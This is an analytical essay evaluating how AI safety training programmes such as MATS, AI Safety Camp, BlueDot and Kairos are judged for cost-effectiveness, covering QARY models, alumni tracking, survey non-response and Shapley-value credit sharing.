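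The Center also tested the less contentious inputs, changing groups of them by factors of up to about three. Most results for the student programmes moved by less than a factor of three, which the Center calls "surprisingly stable (on log scale)". That is stable enough to show that the stipends and Atlas differ in cost-effectiveness, but not that the stipends are better than paying a scientist, which is only half as cost-effective in the table. The result for the social was less stable because only half of its tiny budget was available for guests, so a moderate rise in labour costs could use up all the money before anyone came.

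Readers have also questioned the ability weights, and one asked how the Center had arrived at averages of 1.1 for Atlas students, 0.9 for MLSS students and 1.5 for PhD students in the student group. These adjustments are too small to affect the ranking much. The Center kept them small because it is hard to tell in advance who will be an exceptional researcher, even if the differences between researchers look enormous in hindsight.

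The model's assumptions about the researchers in its two direct grants were much less cautious. It set their ability at 10, on the assumption that a funder can reliably pick unusually productive people. One scientist can therefore produce 84 QARYs in a year, a figure that confused several readers. Multiplying 10 for ability by 10 for trojans gives 100, which the discount and a slight loss of productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student produces only 8.7 in five years because PhD students count as a tenth of a scientist, are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, and do much of the work later.

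Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the public code, found that every ability setting there was 1, and asked where the 10 came from. No one seems to have answered. The published 84 must include the factor, so most likely either it is set outside the files the reader checked or the public settings differ from those used for the published results. This matters for the comparison with direct funding because, with an ability of 1, the scientist would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and even MLSS would be slightly better value.

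### What a QARY leaves out

The model counts only technical research. It assigns no value to work by politicians, lobbyists, military leaders or people who advise governments on AI, so a policy fellowship whose alumni wrote good legislation would have no measured impact. It also leaves out most of the value of founders and research managers, because it has weights only for scientists, professors, engineers and PhD students.

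The Center suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits. For example, a funder might decide that one year of good policy work is worth two QARYs. This would make the funder's decisions consistent, but the exchange rate would be another guess, probably harder to make than most of those already in the model.

Neither analysis describes a topic with a negative weight, so an alumnus who joins a team that makes AI more capable counts the same as one who moves to a harmless, irrelevant subject. A negative weight would be easy to add.

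The model also leaves out interactions between programmes. If cutting the student group meant that fewer good undergraduates heard about the stipends, the estimate for the stipends would still be 340. The Center acknowledges that the model omits these interactions, as well as threshold effects (a programme achieves little until it reaches a certain size) and diffuse effects (small benefits spread over many people).

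### The case for making the guesses public

The final figures depend on so many guesses that they are not very useful by themselves. The Center intended the models to "support — not determine" decisions, and said that a programme with a low score isn't necessarily a bad part of a portfolio. Its main defence of the models is that people can dispute explicit assumptions one at a time. For example, two funders who disagree about a student course may find that they disagree only about the discount, and can then argue about that.

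The code makes it fairly easy to compare assumptions. According to *Parameters*, each set of inputs for a world with the programme has a matching set for a world without it. Users can add rival versions, and the guide shows how to compare the views of two invented people, Alice and Bob, side by side. The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* lists definitions and values, with a separate glossary for the most contentious concepts.

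This defence is convincing but incomplete. An intuition that student groups are "very good" can be just as wrong as the Center's estimate, and it is much harder to correct. The Center also chose QARYs partly because their components are easier to measure than a change in the risk of catastrophe. But a reader who wants to dispute an input needs to know what evidence supports it. One reader said the model would be easier to use if the Center distinguished its own views from evidence such as feedback surveys. For relevance, this distinction would matter more than any refinement of the formula.

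Few people seem to have taken up the Center's invitation to build on the model. The Center for AI Safety's public code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, has only three recorded changes and no formal releases, and no updated estimates appear to have followed. A reader asked whether the results had changed which programmes the Center runs, but apparently got no answer. In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism linked to the student analysis when it advertised for a co-founder of a new organisation to support AI safety groups.

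QARYs have also been used in a discussion of AI Safety Camp's impact. Sam Holton assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces ten QARYs, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton thought this was similar to the Center's figure for MLSS, but the final MLSS figure is 19, and 333 is much closer to the figure for stipends. Another commenter pointed out that at a 20% discount rate even an infinitely long career adds up to only about five years, and that the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. A revised calculation gave ten years of work a discounted value of 4.5 and assumed that only half of the alumni become scientists, which lowered the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before people start would halve it again to just under 40, an almost ninefold reduction from the original estimate without any new evidence about the camp.

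## Tracking alumni and counting additional researchers

The QARY model predicts participants' careers from assumptions. Another approach is to wait a few years and look up what the alumni are actually doing. An evaluator finds them in public records, such as LinkedIn profiles and lists of publications, and decides which of them now work on AI safety. The evaluator then subtracts those who would have done so anyway and divides the programme's cost by the number left. If W alumni work on AI safety, B of them would have done so without the programme, and the programme cost C, then

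cost per additional researcher = C ÷ (W − B)

Counting the alumni who work on AI safety takes time, but it can be done. There is no record of how many of them would have joined the field without the programme. When most would have, a small error in estimating that number greatly changes the estimated cost per additional researcher. Suppose a programme costs $100,000 and 40 of its alumni work on AI safety. If 30 of them would have done so anyway, each additional researcher cost $10,000. If the true number is 35, the cost doubles to $20,000, and if it is 38, the cost is $50,000.

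### Arb's study of AI Safety Camp

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. That assessment is Holton and Yagudin (2024), *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*.

Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp with friends in its community, so the assessment was not entirely an outsider's view. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but Arb invited them and two of the camp's organisers to comment before publication. It is reassuring that the assessment includes figures that are bad for the camp. Still, its most important step is a judgement about whose career the camp changed, and friendly evaluators could easily be a little generous in making it.

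Arb Research looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose these camps because enough time had passed for people to publish, and because all three ran online. Of the 101, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Arb calls this the optimistic estimate, since it assumes that none of the 21 would have published without the camp.

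For a more conservative estimate, Arb removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction. Arb considered Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, typical of them.

The filter may make mistakes in both directions. Some of the eight were presumably interested in AI safety before they applied and might have started publishing at about the same time without the camp. An experienced machine-learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp would not count, and would often fail the first test because their earlier papers were about AI, although that could be the most valuable kind of conversion. So 7.9% is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be lower.

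Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies. Four people (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Elsewhere in the assessment, Arb mentions five people who called the camp pivotal. One of them is Leech, a director of Arb, who makes up a fifth or a quarter of the survey's conversions, depending on which count is used. This has little effect on the main estimate, which Arb based on the 101 people it tracked.

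Holton estimated with 70% confidence that a future camp would convert 5 to 10% of its participants. Chance alone would produce a range about that wide when eight out of 101 people meet a criterion, so the estimate barely allows for mistakes about which people the camp converted. At the more usual 95% confidence level, chance alone gives a range of about 4 to 15%.

### From conversion rates to costs

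With Arb's figures of 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, each conversion rate implies a range of costs.

| Basis for the conversion rate | New researchers per 100 participants | Cost of each on a $60,000 budget | Cost of each on a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of the 101 people tracked | 20.8 | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Top of Arb's range | 10 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 8 of the 101 people tracked | 7.9 | $7,600 | $38,000 |
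| Bottom of Arb's range | 5 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 of all 249 participants | 1.6 | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Arb's headline estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower than its full range of $6,000 to $60,000. The last row uses a rate that Arb mentions but doesn't use to estimate costs. That rate is calculated as if everyone who didn't answer the survey was unaffected by the camp.

To judge whether these costs are good value, Arb compared them with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. A year of training for someone moving into AI safety cost the fund about $53,000, and a year of an existing researcher's work cost about $80,000. Arb assumed, in the grants' favour, that every training grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have joined, and still found the camp as cheap or cheaper.

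That conclusion depends heavily on the camp's budget. On a $60,000 budget, the camp costs less than $53,000 per new researcher if it converts at least 1.1% of participants, which it does even in the most pessimistic row. On a $300,000 budget, it has to convert at least 5.7%. The evidence therefore supports funding a cheap camp much more strongly than an expensive one, unless the extra money raises the conversion rate.

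The conversion rates also come from earlier, smaller camps than the ones the budget would fund. The fourth camp had 32 participants, excluding research leads, and the ninth had 130. If the camp grew by admitting people who were less likely to stay in the field, the old rates are too high for the current camp. The costs exclude participants' time.

### When alumni don't reply

The survey shows how much missing alumni can affect an estimate. Of 249 participants, 24 replied. The camp's overall conversion rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (4 out of 249), if it converted none of the other 225, to 92% (229 out of 249), if it converted all of them.

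If a share r of alumni answer a survey and a share p of those respondents report a conversion, the conversion rate among all alumni is between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The gap between these bounds is 1 − r, the share of alumni who didn't reply. A survey answered by 90% of alumni therefore leaves a gap of ten percentage points whatever they answer, while Arb's survey leaves a gap of 90.

Nobody thinks that the camp converted all 225, but ruling it out takes an assumption about people who said nothing.

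| Assumption about the 225 people who didn't reply | Conversions among them | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None was converted | 0 | 1.6% |
| They were converted half as often as respondents | 19 | 9.1% |
| They were converted as often as respondents | 37 or 38 | 16.7% |
| All were converted | 225 | 92% |

The most useful assumption is that people who didn't reply were no more likely to be converted than people who did. It lowers the maximum from 92% to 16.7% and is plausible because alumni whose careers the camp changed have more reason to reply. MATS warns that engaged and successful people are heavily overrepresented in its 2025 survey of 123 alumni. Arb notes that people with very negative experiences may also be keen to reply. Their replies would tend to lower the reported rate, but probably not enough to offset those from enthusiasts.

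Public records can also lower the maximum, because someone who does no AI safety work can't be a conversion. Of the 101 people Arb tracked, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on the forum LessWrong. If the same share of non-respondents had done so, and everyone the camp converted has written something, the maximum falls to about 61%. If every conversion has to appear as a first publication after the camp, as in Arb's tracking, it falls to about 20%, but this limit excludes everyone whose work doesn't lead to publications.

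Following up a small random sample would be better than any of these assumptions. Suppose Arb had picked 40 of the 225 at random, persuaded all of them to answer and found two conversions. The estimated overall rate would be about 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 17%, which is far narrower than 1.6 to 92%. This would take 40 phone calls. It works only if nearly everyone in the sample answers, so paying people for their time could be worthwhile.

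### Deciding who works on AI safety

Even when evaluators trace every graduate, they have to decide which outcomes to count. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents described their current work as alignment research, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% working independently. Independent research can mean a funded project or something to do between job applications, so an evaluator might record about 49% or 78% depending on whether they include it. For BlueDot, Thomas-Walters found a claim that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but no definition of an impactful role and no number of graduates.

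Public records cover some kinds of work better than others. Someone who advises a ministry on AI may never publish under their own name. An employee of an AI company may have a vague job title and do research that the company keeps private. A software engineer who spends one day a week on a safety project will probably still give software engineering as their job. Arb's search for publications would miss all three. It would also undercount people who found or run organisations, and the camp's organisers list founders of Apollo Research and BlueDot among their alumni.

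Arb's search can also count too many people, because it accepts publications on AI in general. Someone whose only paper after the camp is about making image recognition faster could be one of the 21.

These errors can distort comparisons between programmes. Suppose two fellowships each bring ten people into the field. A search finds nine from the first, who joined universities, but only three from the second, who joined governments. If the fellowships cost the same, the second looks three times as expensive per additional person because of where its alumni work. A cautious evaluator would put people with no informative record in a separate "unknown" category and calculate the result twice, once counting all of them as in the field and once counting none.

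### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* applies the same method to an online course. The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. From CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, they judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched for everyone online, surveyed alumni and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot Impact published the analysis in May 2024 with a headline that gave the rise as 5 to 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

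BlueDot then divided the increase of 105 people into two groups:

- Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. They either planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.
- Eighty-five already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for how to do it. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

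The division relies partly on what applicants wrote in their application forms before the course. This is a strength because people can misremember their old plans after a career change.

At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000. Dividing by all 105 gives £1,400 per person, and dividing by the 20 gives £7,500. Even £7,500 may be too low, because the body of the analysis credits the course with "most of" the 20, while its conclusion credits it with all of them. If "most" means 11, each conversion cost nearly £14,000.

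The 20 conversions are 5.8% of the students, which is close to Arb's 7.9% for AI Safety Camp. The similarity doesn't mean much, because BlueDot identified conversions from career plans and Arb used publications and past experience. Comparing BlueDot's 105 with Arb's eight would be a worse mistake, since the 105 include everyone who joined the field and the eight are only those whom the camp may have converted.

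The course probably converted some of the 85 as well. Some who wanted a job in AI safety might not have got one without the course, and a few with tentative plans might have given up. If the course converted one in ten of the 85, that would add eight or nine conversions and increase the total by over 40%. Bringing the others into the field sooner also has some value. If all 85 started six months sooner because of the course, that would add about 43 years of work, but BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time they saved.

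Another problem is that BlueDot counts everyone who received an offer, and admits that in 2022 it didn't know who attended each session or did the reading. Some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week and would still be counted as successes, although the course is very unlikely to have changed their careers.

### Why a before-and-after rise is not an effect

The rise from 5 to 36% almost certainly overstates the effect of the course. The effect would be the full 31 percentage points only if the share would have stayed at 5% for two years without the course, and there are several reasons to expect it would have risen.

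People tend to take a course on AI alignment when they are already thinking of working on it. Of the 105 who joined the field, 85 had said on their application forms that they were considering it. Students graduate and look for jobs whether or not they take an online course. The field was also growing quickly, so anyone who wanted to enter it had more openings to apply for.

Suppose that 60 of the 85 and four of the 20 would have been working on AI safety by 2024 even without the course. The share in the field would have risen from 5 to 24% anyway, and the course would be responsible for only the remaining 12 points, or 41 people. Some of those 41 would have entered the field later without the course, so its effect would shrink further over time. These numbers are invented, but they fit BlueDot's data as well as an effect of 105 people does.

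Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, made a similar point in 2024. According to Thomas-Walters, Bernardi thought organisers can never know which steps people took because of a course, since people sign up for courses on subjects they already care about. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a good control group could show the average effect of a course even if nobody can say which individuals it changed. But a before-and-after comparison can't show the average effect or identify those individuals.

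Results from one cohort may not apply to later ones either. The 80,000 Hours figures given earlier imply that at most 14% of all BlueDot participants now have full-time roles in AI safety, compared with 36% for the 2022 course. Later participants have had less time to change jobs, so the gap doesn't show that the courses got worse. BlueDot says they improved a lot, with better exercises and trained facilitators. But a funder who multiplied the number of new students by 36% would probably overestimate the number of new researchers.

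### Christopher Clay's 647 fellows

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the source of the earlier data on overlap between fellowships, reports that around 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and decided subjectively who counted, and says that the results were put together very quickly and are only a rough guide.

The sources disagree about when Clay published this post. Thomas-Walters gives January 2024, which must be too early. The 72 people who answered MATS's survey in 2024 were 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, so only about 157 people had finished MATS by the end of summer 2023. Clay found 218 MATS profiles and thought the dataset covered a third to a half of all alumni, which implies well over 400 people. One of Clay's readers cites MATS's claim of 446. The post was online by February 2026 and was probably fairly new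 then.

The 80% mostly describes where fellows are soon after the programme, so it may be a poor guide to how many stay for a decade. If MATS had 157 alumni in 2023 and 446 when Clay collected the profiles, about two thirds of the 446 had finished in the previous two or three years. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship.

Because Clay could include only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, the calculation used for survey replies applies here too. If the dataset covers a third of alumni, the true share in AI safety could be from 27% to 93%. If it covers half, the range is 40% to 90%.

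The reader who noticed the gap in MATS profiles suggested two explanations. People who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profile because new employers don't recognise it, while senior people may drop it to avoid unsolicited messages. The reader thought the first more likely, and if it is right, the 80% figure is too high. If alumni without a profile in the dataset are half as likely to be in AI safety as those with one, the overall share is between 53% and 60%.

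Clay found it encouraging that the 80% result is so close to MATS's 78%. But MATS's figure comes from the 46% of alumni who answered a survey, and Clay's comes from people who mention their fellowship publicly. Both groups probably overrepresent people who stayed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even a perfect retention figure would provide only W, not the share of fellows who would have been in the field anyway. If 80% of fellows stay in the field and 70% would have been there without the fellowship, it added ten people for every 100 places. If only 30% would have been there, it added 50. Clay calls the counterfactual the "Golden Egg" and has publicly asked for help finding it.

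### ML4Good's assessment

ML4Good's staff published an impact assessment in 2026, prompted by Thomas-Walters's audit. They had already used the work in a funding application. They say the assessment gives a full cost per outcome, reports the survey's response rate and tries to extrapolate to people who didn't reply. Thomas-Walters found that only one of the 17 programmes in the audit, which did not include ML4Good, published a full cost per outcome, and only two gave response rates.

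The full cost of a training programme can be much higher than the cost of running the event. Suppose a bootcamp spends $40,000 on food, accommodation and teaching, and its share of the organisation's salaries, advertising and admissions work is another $60,000. If it produces five additional researchers, each costs $8,000 when only the event spending is counted and $20,000 when the shared costs are included. For a small bootcamp with a careful selection process, the full figure is the one to compare with a grant to a researcher.

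Adjusting for missing replies is better than treating respondents as typical, but it requires some information about the people who didn't reply. One method is to compare alumni who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second work on AI safety, the figure for people who never answered is probably 30% or lower. Organisers can also use application forms to check whether non-respondents were less experienced or less committed when they applied.

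ML4Good's staff say they chose their measures of success before sending the survey, so they couldn't pick whichever one turned out best. But they didn't choose them before the bootcamps. The assessment also has no comparison group, though the staff hope to follow up with applicants they reject for their next cohort.

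## Asking people what changed their careers

Public records show where alumni work but not why they work there, so organisers and funders also ask people directly. Alumni surveys ask people who took part in a programme what it did for them, while field surveys ask people who already do valued work what led them to it. MATS has published the results of two alumni surveys, and Coefficient Giving has published the results of two field surveys.

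### The MATS alumni surveys

The survey that MATS published in 2024 is now mainly of historical interest, because its 72 respondents had all finished the programme by summer 2023, and 446 fellows had been through it by the time MATS was recruiting for summer 2026. Only 46% of alumni replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, so the share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere between 36% and 90%.

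MATS also asked about the counterfactual, which few programmes do. Of those who answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the 78% figure presumably excludes the rest. If so, it represents about 38 people, or 53% of respondents.

This figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" and "probably", which are very different answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means 80%. Then about 23% of the publications depended on MATS if all 38 people chose "possibly", and about 62% if they all chose "probably". MATS must have had the separate counts, and could easily have narrowed this range by publishing them.

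MATS can also lead to a publication without changing its author's career. A paper that grew out of a MATS project could hardly have existed without MATS, but its author might have written a different one somewhere else. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, which many people write without any fellowship. Ten percent said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it made the quality "much higher". The published results don't include how many respondents thought they would have been in the field anyway, which is the figure a funder would most like to have.

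Thirty percent of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Critics take this as a sign that MATS selects people who would have done safety research anyway. They may be right, but people who valued the fellowship highly would probably give the same answer. At most, this shows that the stipend didn't decide whether these people came. Even that is uncertain, because they answered after the fellowship, when they knew how it had turned out and had nothing to lose by sounding committed.

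MATS also asked about negative effects, and some of the replies are more informative than the percentages. One person said they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said the experience was slightly negative overall and slowed their involvement in the field. A third wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, which an evaluator counting conversions would record as a success, but they weren't sure whether the change was for the better.

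The newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents and also over-represents successful and engaged alumni. The unsigned analysis of MATS's records lists the ways respondents thought the fellowship had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
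| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table, although the analyst concludes from it that connections and CVs dominate and that alumni name skills less often. Adding CVs, connections and references together gives 75 mentions, which could support that conclusion, but the same person may have chosen all three. The column adds up to 126, more than the number of respondents, so at least some people chose more than one. Skills also led in 2024, when MATS asked how it had helped alumni get through hiring rounds. That year 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned career capital that employers could recognise. The gap in 2025 is so small that skills and credentials probably matter about equally to the alumni who reply.

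The employment figures from the 2025 survey look wrong. In the text, the analyst puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations at 50 to 80% or more, but the table by cohort, which covers 106 people, works out at about 95%. The table also shows about 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least three quarters of the respondents would have to be in both groups. That is surely too many, even though some people do safety work at those companies. It's better not to use either figure until someone corrects the table.

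The publication figures are more believable, but they depend heavily on when the survey goes out. About 75% of respondents from the fourth to seventh cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 36% of those from the eighth, who had had the least time to publish. A funder who compared the two groups without allowing for the difference in time would conclude that MATS had got much worse.

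Ryan Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but it doesn't seem to have come out yet. According to MATS's recruitment notice for summer 2026, about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Ten per cent of 446 alumni would be about 45 founders, which is a lot for a programme of this size. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hasn't published the results, so the funder may know much more than the public.

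### Whether participants can judge what a programme did

All of this assumes that people can tell how a programme changed their lives. Economists have tested that assumption on government employment programmes, where random assignment lets them estimate the real effect. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) used data from three American experiments. The economists estimated how much different kinds of participants had gained, then checked whether those who had gained more were also more likely to say the programme had helped them.

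Two of the experiments found essentially no relationship. The third, of a Connecticut programme called Jobs First, found a modest one, mostly among older participants. The authors suspect that the Jobs First survey did better because it worded the question differently. Overall, they see "little reason for confidence" in analyses based on the questions evaluators ask now.

The answers still followed a pattern. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a separate paper by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox on the largest programme, found that people's ratings rose with the amount of help they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved. Participants seem to compare their situation before and after the training without considering what would have happened otherwise, so somebody who was unemployed before and has a job now concludes that the training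 worked.

If MATS alumni reason the same way, those with the best jobs will give MATS the most credit, whether or not it made a difference. Each would be comparing their own career before and after the programme, which is the kind of comparison that made BlueDot's 2022 course look so effective. Asking more alumni wouldn't help, because the error doesn't average out.

It's unclear how far these results carry over to fellows in AI safety, who may know their alternatives better than the average person in a job-training scheme, since many of them have other offers. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he came close to accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before deciding to spend a year on AI safety internships. That is much better evidence than a rating out of ten, because it names a specific alternative that somebody could check. Surveys would be more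 useful if they asked people which offers they turned down, what they had planned to be doing a year later, and how likely they thought they were to enter the field anyway.

### The retrospective behind Kairos's $50 million

Kairos, founded in 2024, runs the mentoring programme SPAR and supports university AI safety groups. In 2026 it announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. In what it calls a "shallow retrospective", Kairos had identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes.

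The figure of 80 is the number of past participants Kairos counted as successes, not the sample size. Kairos went through its records of all past participants, had an AI agent search for those now in full-time AI safety roles, and then checked each one by hand against a fairly strict standard for which organisations count. This kind of alumni tracking is a good way to find successes because, unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on anyone replying. It probably misses some people, which is why Kairos calls the estimate conservative.

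Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a rate. Its programmes have grown quickly, and it expects to accept well over 500 people in the latest round of SPAR alone. Eighty successes would be a rate of 10% among 800 participants but only 4% among 2,000. Kairos has the list, so it could easily publish the total.

Kairos concludes that "a large fraction" of the outcomes are mainly due to its own efforts. Its reasons are that its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had not been through anyone else's programmes, and it surveys participants before and after. The second reason is stronger than what most programmes can offer, because fewer other programmes can claim credit for the same people. But someone who has only been through Kairos's programmes might have gone to BlueDot if Kairos hadn't existed.

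The 80 are also a weak guide to what $50 million will buy. Kairos had only three staff until January 2026, so those people probably cost little. If the new money produced another 80 over two years and nothing else, each would cost $625,000 even if Kairos deserved all the credit. Reducing that to $100,000 each would take 500 additional people. An organisation growing this fast might manage that, and some of the money will go to an incubator and other projects that aren't mainly meant to place people in jobs. Still, the case for the grant depends on growth, and the retrospective can support only a small part of that case.

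### Coefficient Giving's field surveys

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who were doing, or interested in doing, "longtermist priority work", which includes reducing risks from AI and from engineered diseases. According to Eli Rose's post on the methodology, advisers in each area recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Some of those advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to fill in the survey, which took perhaps three hours, and offered them $200 each. It got 217 replies, a response rate of about 90%.

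So non-response, the main problem for MATS, hardly matters here. The problem is that the list included very few people who started down the path and then left it. Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey is "primarily data about success stories".

A field survey can show what share of successful people took part in a programme, but it can't show the programme's success rate, which is the share of participants who became successful. In the 2023 survey, 82 people named a university group as one of their main influences. Those 82 would be 8.2% of members if such groups had reached 1,000 people and 0.4% if they had reached 20,000, and the survey results would be the same in either case.

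A funder may not always need the rate, though. Suppose a field survey covers everyone whose work matters, and 20 of them each owe a quarter of their career to a programme that cost $1 million. The programme has produced the equivalent of five careers at $200,000 each, whether 100 or 10,000 people took part, because the other participants add nothing to the total. This works only if the survey finds nearly everyone whose work matters. It also ignores harm, and Rose points out that the survey would have missed anyone these communities had put off completely.

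### What the field surveys found

*What Helped and Hindered Our Respondents* reports a survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people to think of everything since their teens that had made them more likely to do good than their peers, and then to choose the four most important things. The 217 respondents made 867 choices. About half of the choices had no clear connection to effective altruism (the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) or related ideas, such as "my mom" and a naturally open mind. A programme's own alumni survey would not have found these, because alumni surveys ask about the programme.

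Respondents also rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups on how much each had helped or hindered them. The most helpful got about 40 times as many points as the least helpful, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose's team had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The result may be flatter partly because the scale had only three levels of help, and respondents could use the top one only three times.

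Open Philanthropy then weighted each respondent by a guess at how much good their career would do. This makes sense if impact is heavy-tailed, but it can produce odd results. OpenAI scored far higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to get high weights and to say their employer had increased their impact.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was similar. Of 329 respondents, 60% included in their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the EAG and EAGx conferences (12%), and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk (11%).

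Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have led them to think of things the funder had paid for. In 2020 the replies weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

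Even without these biases, the 60% would be less impressive than it sounds, because a funder that supports most of the programmes in a field will appear on most people's lists. Naming something as a top-four influence also doesn't mean a person's career depended on it.

The survey offers little direct support for training programmes in particular. Redwood Research's bootcamps got seven mentions, MATS and the Atlas Fellowship six each, and BlueDot's online course five. These 24 mentions came from at most about 7% of respondents. But the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and MATS only started in the winter of 2021–22. University groups had existed for much longer and reached many more people, so the low counts are no reason to think that training programmes do less for each participant.

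Bergal also collected individual stories, and admits to cherry-picking them. They are too few and too favourable to support any estimate, but they show how influences combine. Adam Kaufman credits the conversation with Buck Shlegeris with probably getting him his job. He also thinks the Harvard AI safety group was probably necessary for him to consider the field seriously, and he calls an internship at Redwood through MATS necessary too. If he is right about all three, an evaluator could credit each of them with his whole career.

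### Who gets the credit for Apollo Research

Apollo Research appears in even more people's results. In its recruitment notice, MATS lists it first among the start-ups that alumni co-founded, and Marius Hobbhahn agrees that Apollo needed MATS. But he also credits personal grants. He had worried about money and about giving up a stable career, and with a grant he no longer had an excuse.

AI Safety Camp can also claim some credit for Apollo. Respondents to Arb Research's survey listed Apollo among the projects they had gone on to do with people from the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo when Arb wrote its assessment, called the camp pivotal to starting work in AI safety. However, his statement is about one researcher's career and doesn't show that the camp was essential to Apollo.

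None of these people is necessarily exaggerating. If Apollo needed both MATS and the grant, people can correctly give each 100% of the credit for Apollo, which adds up to 200%.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides credit among contributors so that their shares add up to 100%. If the contributors arrive one at a time, each gets credit for how much the total increases when they join those already there. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival. The Effective Altruism Forum defines it as the average of a contributor's counterfactual impact over the ways the group could have come together.

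Two contributors can arrive in only two orders. Whichever of MATS and the grant arrives first adds nothing by itself, and the second adds the whole of Apollo, so each gets half the credit. The table also includes two other invented histories.

| What Apollo needed | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| MATS and the grant | MATS 100%, grant 100% | MATS 50%, grant 50% |
| Either MATS or the grant | MATS 0%, grant 0% | MATS 50%, grant 50% |
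| MATS, and either the grant or the camp | MATS 100%, grant 0%, camp 0% | MATS 67%, grant 17%, camp 17% |

In the second row, the counterfactual claims add up to less than the total instead of more. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* page lists the Shapley division's advantages: the shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, and the order in which people actually joined makes no difference.

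Rose's team did something similar on a small scale in 2020. When a respondent named a workshop that two organisations had run jointly, the team gave each organisation half a mention.

### For and against Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up doing less good together. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, two donors can either fund a shared project worth 15 units, which needs both donations, or fund separate projects worth 10 units each. The separate projects produce more in total (20 units), but each donor has a higher counterfactual impact with the shared one (15 rather than 10). Shapley values favour the separate projects, since each donor gets 10 units for a separate project and 7.5 for the shared one.

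The philosopher William MacAskill holds that the good someone does is the difference between what happens because of their actions and what would have happened anyway. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that this standard works badly for people who are cooperating, because each of them treats what the others do as fixed.

Sometimes the other people's choices are already fixed. Suppose that one of Sempere's donors has already given to the shared project and can't take the money back. If the other donor follows the Shapley values, they will choose a separate project, because it credits them with 10 units rather than 7.5. The first donation is then wasted, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. If the second donor had used counterfactual impact, they would have correctly chosen the shared project. The example shows that donors should talk to each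 other before giving, whatever measure they use.

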